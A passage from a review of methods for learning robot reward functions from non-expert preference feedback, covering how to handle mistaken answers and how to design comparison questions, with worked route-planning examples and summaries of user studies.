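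The researchers also replaced the simulated teacher with AI models that can interpret images, and asked them to compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, yet training on its answers produced a score of −201, where higher is better, compared with −2,237 for training on answers with the same share of random mistakes. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical pictures. An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how a robot will behave, and this probably applies to the students' 40% error rate too. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal, none of the models gave answers good enough to teach the robot.

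The study didn't test which of these patterns human mistakes follow. Li and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Deciding whose answers to trust

If the same people answer many questions, a system can judge the person as well as each answer. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give every respondent a trust value, α, which the system learns together with the reward function:

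P(this person picks B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R(B) − R(A))))

This is the usual formula with a separate consistency parameter, α, for each person, except that α can be negative. A person who usually agrees with the learned reward gets a positive value, and one who guesses gets a value near zero and has little influence. Someone who is reliably wrong, perhaps because they confused the two buttons, gets a negative value, and the system learns from the reverse of their answers.

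In a simulation with three reliable respondents and one who always favored the wrong answer, the method learned the right reward function in all 200 runs. It also trained a simulated arm to sweep a ball into a hole about 85% of the time. RIME succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never did.

With one reliable respondent and three unreliable ones, the method learned the exact opposite of the right reward function in every run. In the method's formula, flipping the sign of both the reward function and everyone's trust value leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so the answers alone can't show whether three respondents are honest and one is a contrarian, or the reverse. Because the method starts by trusting everyone equally, it ends up treating the majority as reliable. Collecting more answers didn't help when unreliable respondents outnumbered reliable ones.

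The method also assumes that everybody wants the same thing. Suppose most of the questions ask people to choose between options like A and B, and three engineers prefer A while one resident prefers B. The system will learn that A is better, and it may give the resident a negative trust value and then count the resident's vote for B as evidence for A. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override valid minority views in this way. All of their respondents were programs, so the method's effect on real groups is unknown.

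RIME can make a similar mistake with single answers. Suppose a crowd has taught the system to deduct only one point for each close pass. A shortcut saves 12 minutes but passes close to five people, and the system scores it seven points better than the longer route. If the deduction matched people's real priorities, it would be three points per pass, and the shortcut would score three points worse. One careful respondent notices all five passes and rejects the shortcut. The reward model gives that answer a probability of about 0.0009, just under the limit, so RIME would reverse the only correct label.

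Xie and colleagues' method considers many possible reward functions and eliminates those that conflict with people's answers, without judging which individual answers are wrong. If a single conflict eliminated a function, as in Wilde and colleagues' route planner, one wrong answer could permanently rule out the true function. Xie and colleagues therefore set a limit on the share of wrong answers in each batch. With a limit of 20%, a function survives a batch of ten if it fits at least eight answers. They prove that the true function survives as long as no batch exceeds the limit. However, an engineer has to choose the limit without knowing how often people are wrong, and a mistake that many people share could easily push a batch over it.

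Checking people against an expert seems like a way out, since it doesn't depend on what the crowd thinks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse this for people who compare chatbots' replies. In their model, an annotator answers carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance of agreeing with the expert is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how strongly a careful annotator and the expert tend to agree. If c is 0.8, someone who is always careful agrees with the expert 90% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of questions agrees 82% of the time. A company could distinguish them fairly reliably with about 120 checks. If c is only 0.2, because most of the choices are close, the figures are 60% and 58%, and it would need about 4,000.

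The researchers estimate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked answers per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined. They point out that a company that can afford that many expert answers could hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

When novices and experts have different priorities, checking novices' answers against experts' is worse than not checking. In the earlier example, a careful resident agreed with an engineer about routes A and B only a third of the time. A resident who tossed a coin would agree half the time, so the company would dismiss the careful resident first. Expert checks work best on questions of fact, such as whether the robot hit a table.

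Liu and colleagues prefer to repeat some questions and measure how often annotators agree with themselves. This allows annotators to have different priorities, and in their model it usually takes fewer checks. But they assume that careful people rarely change their answers, which isn't true when the options are close. Repeated questions also can't identify someone who misses the same detail every time.

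Agreement between people has the same limitation. It is good evidence of accuracy if they make mistakes independently, but people watching the same clip from the same camera angle are likely to miss the same things. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, for example, rising agreement among the workers didn't lead to higher-scoring walkers.

### Keeping the answers out of the reward function

Another approach is to rely less on people's answers. HuGE, the method in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, uses them only to decide where the robot should explore next, as does Balsells and colleagues' later system. If the robot sets out for the cabinet and ends up at the microwave, HuGE records the attempt as a correct example of how to reach the microwave.

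In simulations with deliberately corrupted answers, the robot learned more slowly as mistakes increased, but it still learned the task. A method that trained directly on a reward function learned from people's comparisons did worse, because mistakes can leave false peaks in that function where the robot gets stuck.

HuGE also trained a real robot with few answers. The robot learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 answers over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 answers over six hours. In both cases it started with five demonstrations, so it didn't learn from the answers alone.

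This protection requires a fixed goal that the system can recognise when the robot reaches it. If the answers are very bad, the robot explores more or less aimlessly, which could take impractically long in a large building and might be dangerous around people. Because HuGE learns only how to reach places, it can't learn that a longer route is worth taking. Lay people's answers could help a delivery robot find a new ward, but an engineer would still need another way to find out how much delay people would accept to keep the robot at a distance.

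## Can questions be designed so that novices answer them well?

Better questions can prevent some mistakes. Choosing different pairs of behaviours, asking for a reason or adding a one-sentence explanation has made questions easier to answer and improved what systems learned from the answers. The studies are small, though, and two of the methods didn't lead to robot behaviour that people noticeably preferred.

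### Choosing which pair to show

Sadigh and colleagues' driving system, as mentioned earlier, picks the pair of behaviours whose answer should eliminate the most candidate reward functions. This rule is called volume removal, and it measures the amount eliminated as a share of the total probability. For two options, the expected share is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the predicted chance that the person will choose the first option, averaged over all the reward functions. The score is highest, at 0.5, when p is 50%.

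A prediction of 50% can mean either that the system hasn't learned which option the person prefers, or that the person has no preference and will have to guess. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it gives the top score to a question with two identical options. In one of their examples, a robot needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and the speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in half, so the person has to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring pair usually stopped at a pair with a slightly lower score.

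Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

information gain = uncertainty of the predicted answer − uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward function were known

Both terms are entropies, measured here in bits, so a coin toss counts as 1 and a certain answer as 0. The second term is an average over the possible reward functions. A good question is therefore one whose answer the system can't predict but the person can give confidently.

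Suppose β = 1 and the system assigns a 50% probability that a person minds a close pass as much as three minutes of delay, and a 50% probability that they mind it as much as one minute. Route A still takes 10 minutes with one close pass, route B takes 12 minutes with none, and route C takes 9 minutes with none. Route E takes 10 minutes with four close passes, and route F takes 18 minutes with none.

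| Question | Volume removed | Uncertainty of the predicted answer | Uncertainty if priorities were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or an identical copy of B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| E or F | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| A or C | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Volume removal rates the first three questions as equally good. Information gain rates the first as worthless and strongly favours the E or F question, because a three-minute person will choose F 98% of the time and a one-minute person will choose E just as reliably. The last question is also fairly easy, but both kinds of people will usually choose C, so the answer reveals very little.

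Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on 15 people with two simulations (a car and a capsule-tossing robot) and on 12 people with a real robot arm. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each one. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart. At the end of the simulations, participants watched the behaviour the system had learned from each set of answers, and significantly preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

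This is good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence that information gain prevents errors. Simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers when pairs were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random.

The rule also depends on the choice model correctly predicting which questions people find hard. The basic model predicts that choosing between E and F will be much easier than choosing between A and B, because the gap in value is four points instead of one. But Shubatt and Yang's work suggests that difficulty depends on the gap relative to how much the options differ. For a three-minute person, E and F differ by 8 points on time and 12 on close passes, so the ratio is 4/20, or 0.2. The ratio for A and B is 1/5, also 0.2, so by this measure the two questions are equally hard. The participants' ratings don't show which prediction is right, because they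 compared information gain with a rule that often produced nearly identical pairs.

A simpler improvement is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference a person notices. With δ = 1, a three-minute person choosing between A and B would pick B 50% of the time, say "about equal" 38% of the time and pick A by mistake 12% of the time, compared with 27% if forced to choose.

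In simulations, offering an "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves, since learning slowed in three of the four tasks when the researchers discarded them. The option still helped when the system didn't know each simulated user's threshold. The studies with real people required a choice every time, so they didn't test this option.

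The same framework can determine when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for example for the respondent's time, and the system stops when no remaining question is expected to provide more information than its penalty. If each question had a penalty of 0.1 bits, A or B would be worth asking but A or C would not. The penalty can also be higher for confusing questions. In one simulation, the researchers lowered the penalty for questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature.

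### Asking for more than a choice

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so researchers have tried to get more from each question. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* describes a system that asks people to compare two simulated drives and then name the feature most responsible for their preference. The system assumes that people usually name the feature that makes the biggest difference to the reward. If β = 1 for this question too, a three-minute person comparing routes A and B would name close passes 73% of the time, and a one-minute person would name them 27% of the time. As described earlier, an answer of "B" raises the probability of the three-minute weighting from 50% to 73%, and if the person also names close passes, it rises to 88%.

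Ten students answered 20 questions of each type. They then watched the driving the system had learned from each set of answers in ten new situations, and chose the version based on feature questions 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also seemed to make more consistent comparisons when they had to give a reason, with an average β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For two options half a point apart, that would raise the share of correct choices from 69% to 94%. But the system with feature questions also chose pairs that differed in fewer ways, which may have made the comparisons easier.

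Participants had to answer twice as many questions, but said they would accept the extra work to help the car learn. They were also comfortable with the feature questions despite their limited technical backgrounds. But the method requires features that people can understand, such as speed or distance to other cars, because a feature like joint torque would be useless to most novices.

People can also show how strongly they prefer an option. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one behaviour to a strong preference for the other. Suppose a person for whom a close pass is as bad as three minutes of delay moves the slider all the way when two routes differ by ten points. This person should move it a tenth of the way towards B when comparing A and B, which differ by one point.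 A plain choice of B would show only that the person finds a close pass worse than two minutes of delay, but a perfectly accurate slider would show that they find it exactly as bad as three.

In simulations, slider answers raised the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86 after 20 questions. The simulated users had a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Real people are less accurate. Based on pilot trials, the researchers had to assume a typical error of 0.35 for them, which would hide the one-tenth preference in the example.

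The slider still helped in two online studies, in which 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm how to serve a drink. After ten questions, the system predicted people's later answers significantly better if it had learned from sliders than from choices with an "about equal" option. The later answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. When participants watched the behaviour the robot had learned, they didn't rate either version significantly higher. They found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive than a choice. A slider may therefore improve a system's estimate of someone's priorities without improving the robot's behaviour for that person.

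Questions can also show people what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot might compare a low path that stacks the dishes properly with a high path that doesn't stack them at all. Someone who sees this question may wrongly conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack. The researchers therefore choose questions by adding two scores, one for information gain and one for how well the question reveals what the robot has learned. Under this rule, both paths in the example would end with the dishes stacked.

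In an online test, 50 people watched sets of questions designed only to be revealing and correctly identified which preferences the robot was still unsure about. But in simulation, a robot that asked only such questions learned no faster than one that asked questions at random, so the researchers combine the two scores.

Ten community members tried the combined rule while teaching a robot arm three household tasks. They found the combined questions easier and more revealing than questions chosen for information gain alone, but did not rate the learned behaviour significantly differently (p = 0.233). The benefit was clearest when ten other people could stop teaching as soon as they thought the robot was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. People stopped after about six with the combined questions, but continued to the limit of twelve with the purely informative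 ones.

Some participants said they were confused when one option was better on height and the other on stacking. The researchers had expected people to handle this ordinary trade-off by choosing the option that was better on the feature they cared about more. The researchers suggest varying one feature at a time when the aim is to learn from the answer. In a follow-up, 50 online workers understood what the robot had learned equally well whether the questions varied one feature or several, but the follow-up didn't test how well people answered.

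A written description of a hypothetical case can state every relevant fact, as a product survey can, and evidence from outside robotics suggests that such descriptions can also help. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied people clarifying what a computer program should do, such as blurring every face in a photo except Alice's. Their tool describes an imaginary photo of three people with different hair, expressions and positions, and the user chooses which faces should stay visible. People answered these multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions that required them to label examples.

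### Redesigning the scene

Sometimes no pair of behaviours makes a good question because the setting is wrong. If the corridors in a building are always empty, for example, no two routes through it will reveal how much somebody minds a close pass. CRED, the method from Tung and colleagues, changes the setting as well as the behaviours. It works as follows:

1. The system draws possible sets of weights from its current estimate and keeps a few that are very different from one another.
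2. It computes the best behaviour for each set.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these behaviours.
4. It repeats the process in other imagined settings, for example with objects in new places on a table or gravel instead of grass on a path, and searches for the setting with the best question.

Each option is therefore a sensible behaviour for somebody, even if it isn't for the person answering.

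Tung and colleagues tested the method on 25 people recruited from a university campus. They told participants to keep a robot arm from carrying coffee over electronics, and to keep a delivery robot off asphalt roads. They compared CRED with two other ways of generating questions. One based its behaviours on the system's average estimate, with some random variation. The other generated random behaviours in randomly altered settings. Each participant answered six questions per method on each task. The table shows median results. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

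| | CRED | Average estimate | Random behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| "It was easy to choose" (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

CRED did significantly better on every comparison except accuracy on the coffee task, where its lead over random behaviours was not significant. The researchers suggest this may be because a few participants didn't follow the instructions. CRED's accuracy on that task also varied less. The middle half of its scores fell within a range of 0.01, compared with 0.88 for the method based on the average estimate.

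Random behaviours were competitive with CRED in simulations of the delivery task, but they did worse with people. These behaviours don't have to reach the destination, so they can show an unusual mix of features. A simulated user can score such routes as easily as any others, but Tung and colleagues found that people had more trouble interpreting them. This is a good reason not to choose between question designs based on simulations alone.

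The accuracy scores depend on how the researchers turned their instructions into numbers. On the delivery task, they set a penalty of one point per unit of total path length and an extra five points per unit of distance on asphalt. Someone could have reasonably followed the instruction to avoid asphalt but weighed it differently against distance.

The study also can't show how well people answer questions about their own priorities in computer-generated settings. Someone may know how they feel about the gravel path outside their home but have no settled view about an imaginary one. The method is also slow to run because it has to search for good behaviours in each setting it considers.

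### Telling people what to look at

If people overlook a feature, the system could tell them to pay attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this idea in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their method is for robots that have already learned something from demonstrations. Somebody who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot may then form a confident but wrong estimate of how much the laptop matters.

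The method first sorts the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they taught badly and those that don't matter for the task. It then builds a starting point, which the researchers call an informed prior, by keeping what it learned about the first group, discarding its estimates for the second and assuming weights close to zero for the third. Choosing questions by information gain then favours the badly taught features, because they have the most uncertainty left.

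The method can also add an explanation to the question. In the experiment, participants were told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, or to the person, and were asked to focus on that distance when comparing the two clips.

Twelve people tried all four combinations of prior (ordinary or informed) and explanation (with or without). The researchers told them the objectives, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. Each participant answered ten questions on each of two tasks per combination, or 80 in all.

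The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward function, by about the same amount. Using both helped the most. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and it lowered the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The informed prior didn't affect workload. Neither change significantly affected whether people felt the questions covered what mattered, and participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four combinations.

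Some participants liked the hint, but others wanted to balance the objectives themselves. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest. This uncertainty is a serious problem for trade-off questions. Suppose the system asks people to focus on close passes when choosing between routes A and B. If they ignore the delay, a three-minute person will choose B 95% of the time and a one-minute person 73% of the time. An answer of "B" then raises the probability of the three-minute weighting from 50% to only 57%, instead of 73%. The hint helps the system learn that people dislike close passes, but makes it harder to learn how much delay they would accept to avoid one.

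The researchers' simulations show a similar effect. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations improved the learned reward at first, but the reward got worse as the questions continued. The answers kept giving information about the named feature but none about how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the system learns, but haven't tested this on people.

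The experiment also tested the system under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers gave it the correct list of neglected features, which in practice it would have to work out and might get wrong. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher who completely ignored the laptop or the person, and every participant started from the same demonstrations. A real demonstrator would probably ignore these features less completely, leaving the robot less to learn.

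### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Training can also change how people answer. In the delivery-van game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge by either the score so far or the quality of the decisions, and this brought their answers closer to the standard they had learned.

Closer agreement with the model didn't always lead to a better reward function. Answers from people trained in the decision-based standard led to near-perfect driving more often than untrained people's answers did, but answers from people trained in the score-based standard led to comparatively poor driving, which the researchers attribute to the mathematical weakness of partial return. The other kind of help, displaying each path's score, isn't practical outside an experiment, because a developer who could calculate the true score wouldn't need to ask people for their preferences.

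Changing the wording of the question is much cheaper than training. Groups of nine people saw one of three versions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking people about immediate outcomes made their answers follow the score-based standard slightly but significantly more closely. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on how closely answers followed the decision-based standard. Even so, when the system interpreted the answers by the matching standard, both questions led to near-perfect driving more often than the neutral question did.

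Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider where the van ended up, including any luck. Instead, the only significant change in their answers was towards judging the decisions and disregarding luck.

One objection is that training people to answer differently may change the preference the researcher is trying to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aren't trying to change what people want. In their account, a person has an underlying reward function and a way of turning it into a choice, and the training changes only the second. They also considered whether the help had simply taught people the game's rules better, and concluded from their full results that it hadn't.

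The reply works for the van game, because the researchers set the rewards and everyone knew them. It is less convincing when people are asked about their own preferences, because what they want may be hard to separate from how they judge. For example, a resident might object to a delivery robot that dashes through closing lift doors even if it always gets through. If a researcher trains the resident to judge only by the outcome, the answers will fit the model better but leave out a real objection.

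Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest getting around this by collecting answers under both standards. In their lottery example, judging by outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, and judging by decisions shows that buying a ticket is a bad idea. A system that learned from both kinds of answer would have more information about what the person values, but the person would have to answer more questions.

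### Which mistakes each method can prevent

| Method | Problem it addresses | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | People have to guess between nearly identical options | 15 people with simulations, 12 with a robot arm |
| "About equal" answers | People have to choose when they see no real difference | Simulated users |
| Feature questions | The system misreads why somebody made a choice | 10 students |
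| Sliders | A choice doesn't show how strong the preference is | 18 and 14 people online |
| Revealing questions | People don't know what the robot has learned | Online workers, 20 community members |
| CRED | The setting offers no clear or informative comparison | 25 people on a campus |
| Naming the uncertain feature | People overlook it | 12 people |
| Training and rewording | People judge by a different standard from the model's | 9 or 10 people in most groups |

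None of these studies compared people with and without technical training, so they can't show whether the methods help novices more than experts. The online workers and community members in Habibian and colleagues' study are probably the closest to ordinary users. The students who answered feature questions had limited technical backgrounds, and most of the people who tried Lyu and colleagues' labelling tool were unfamiliar with robotics.

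Because the methods address different problems, a developer could combine several of them. A hospital might first ask visitors about close passes and include an explanation that mentions them, so that nobody misses the symbol on the floor plan. Once it was clear that visitors dislike close passes, the questions could drop the explanation and offer larger trade-offs, such as four close passes against eight extra minutes, with "about equal" as a third answer. The hospital would also need to check that visitors still notice the close passes without the explanation. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.
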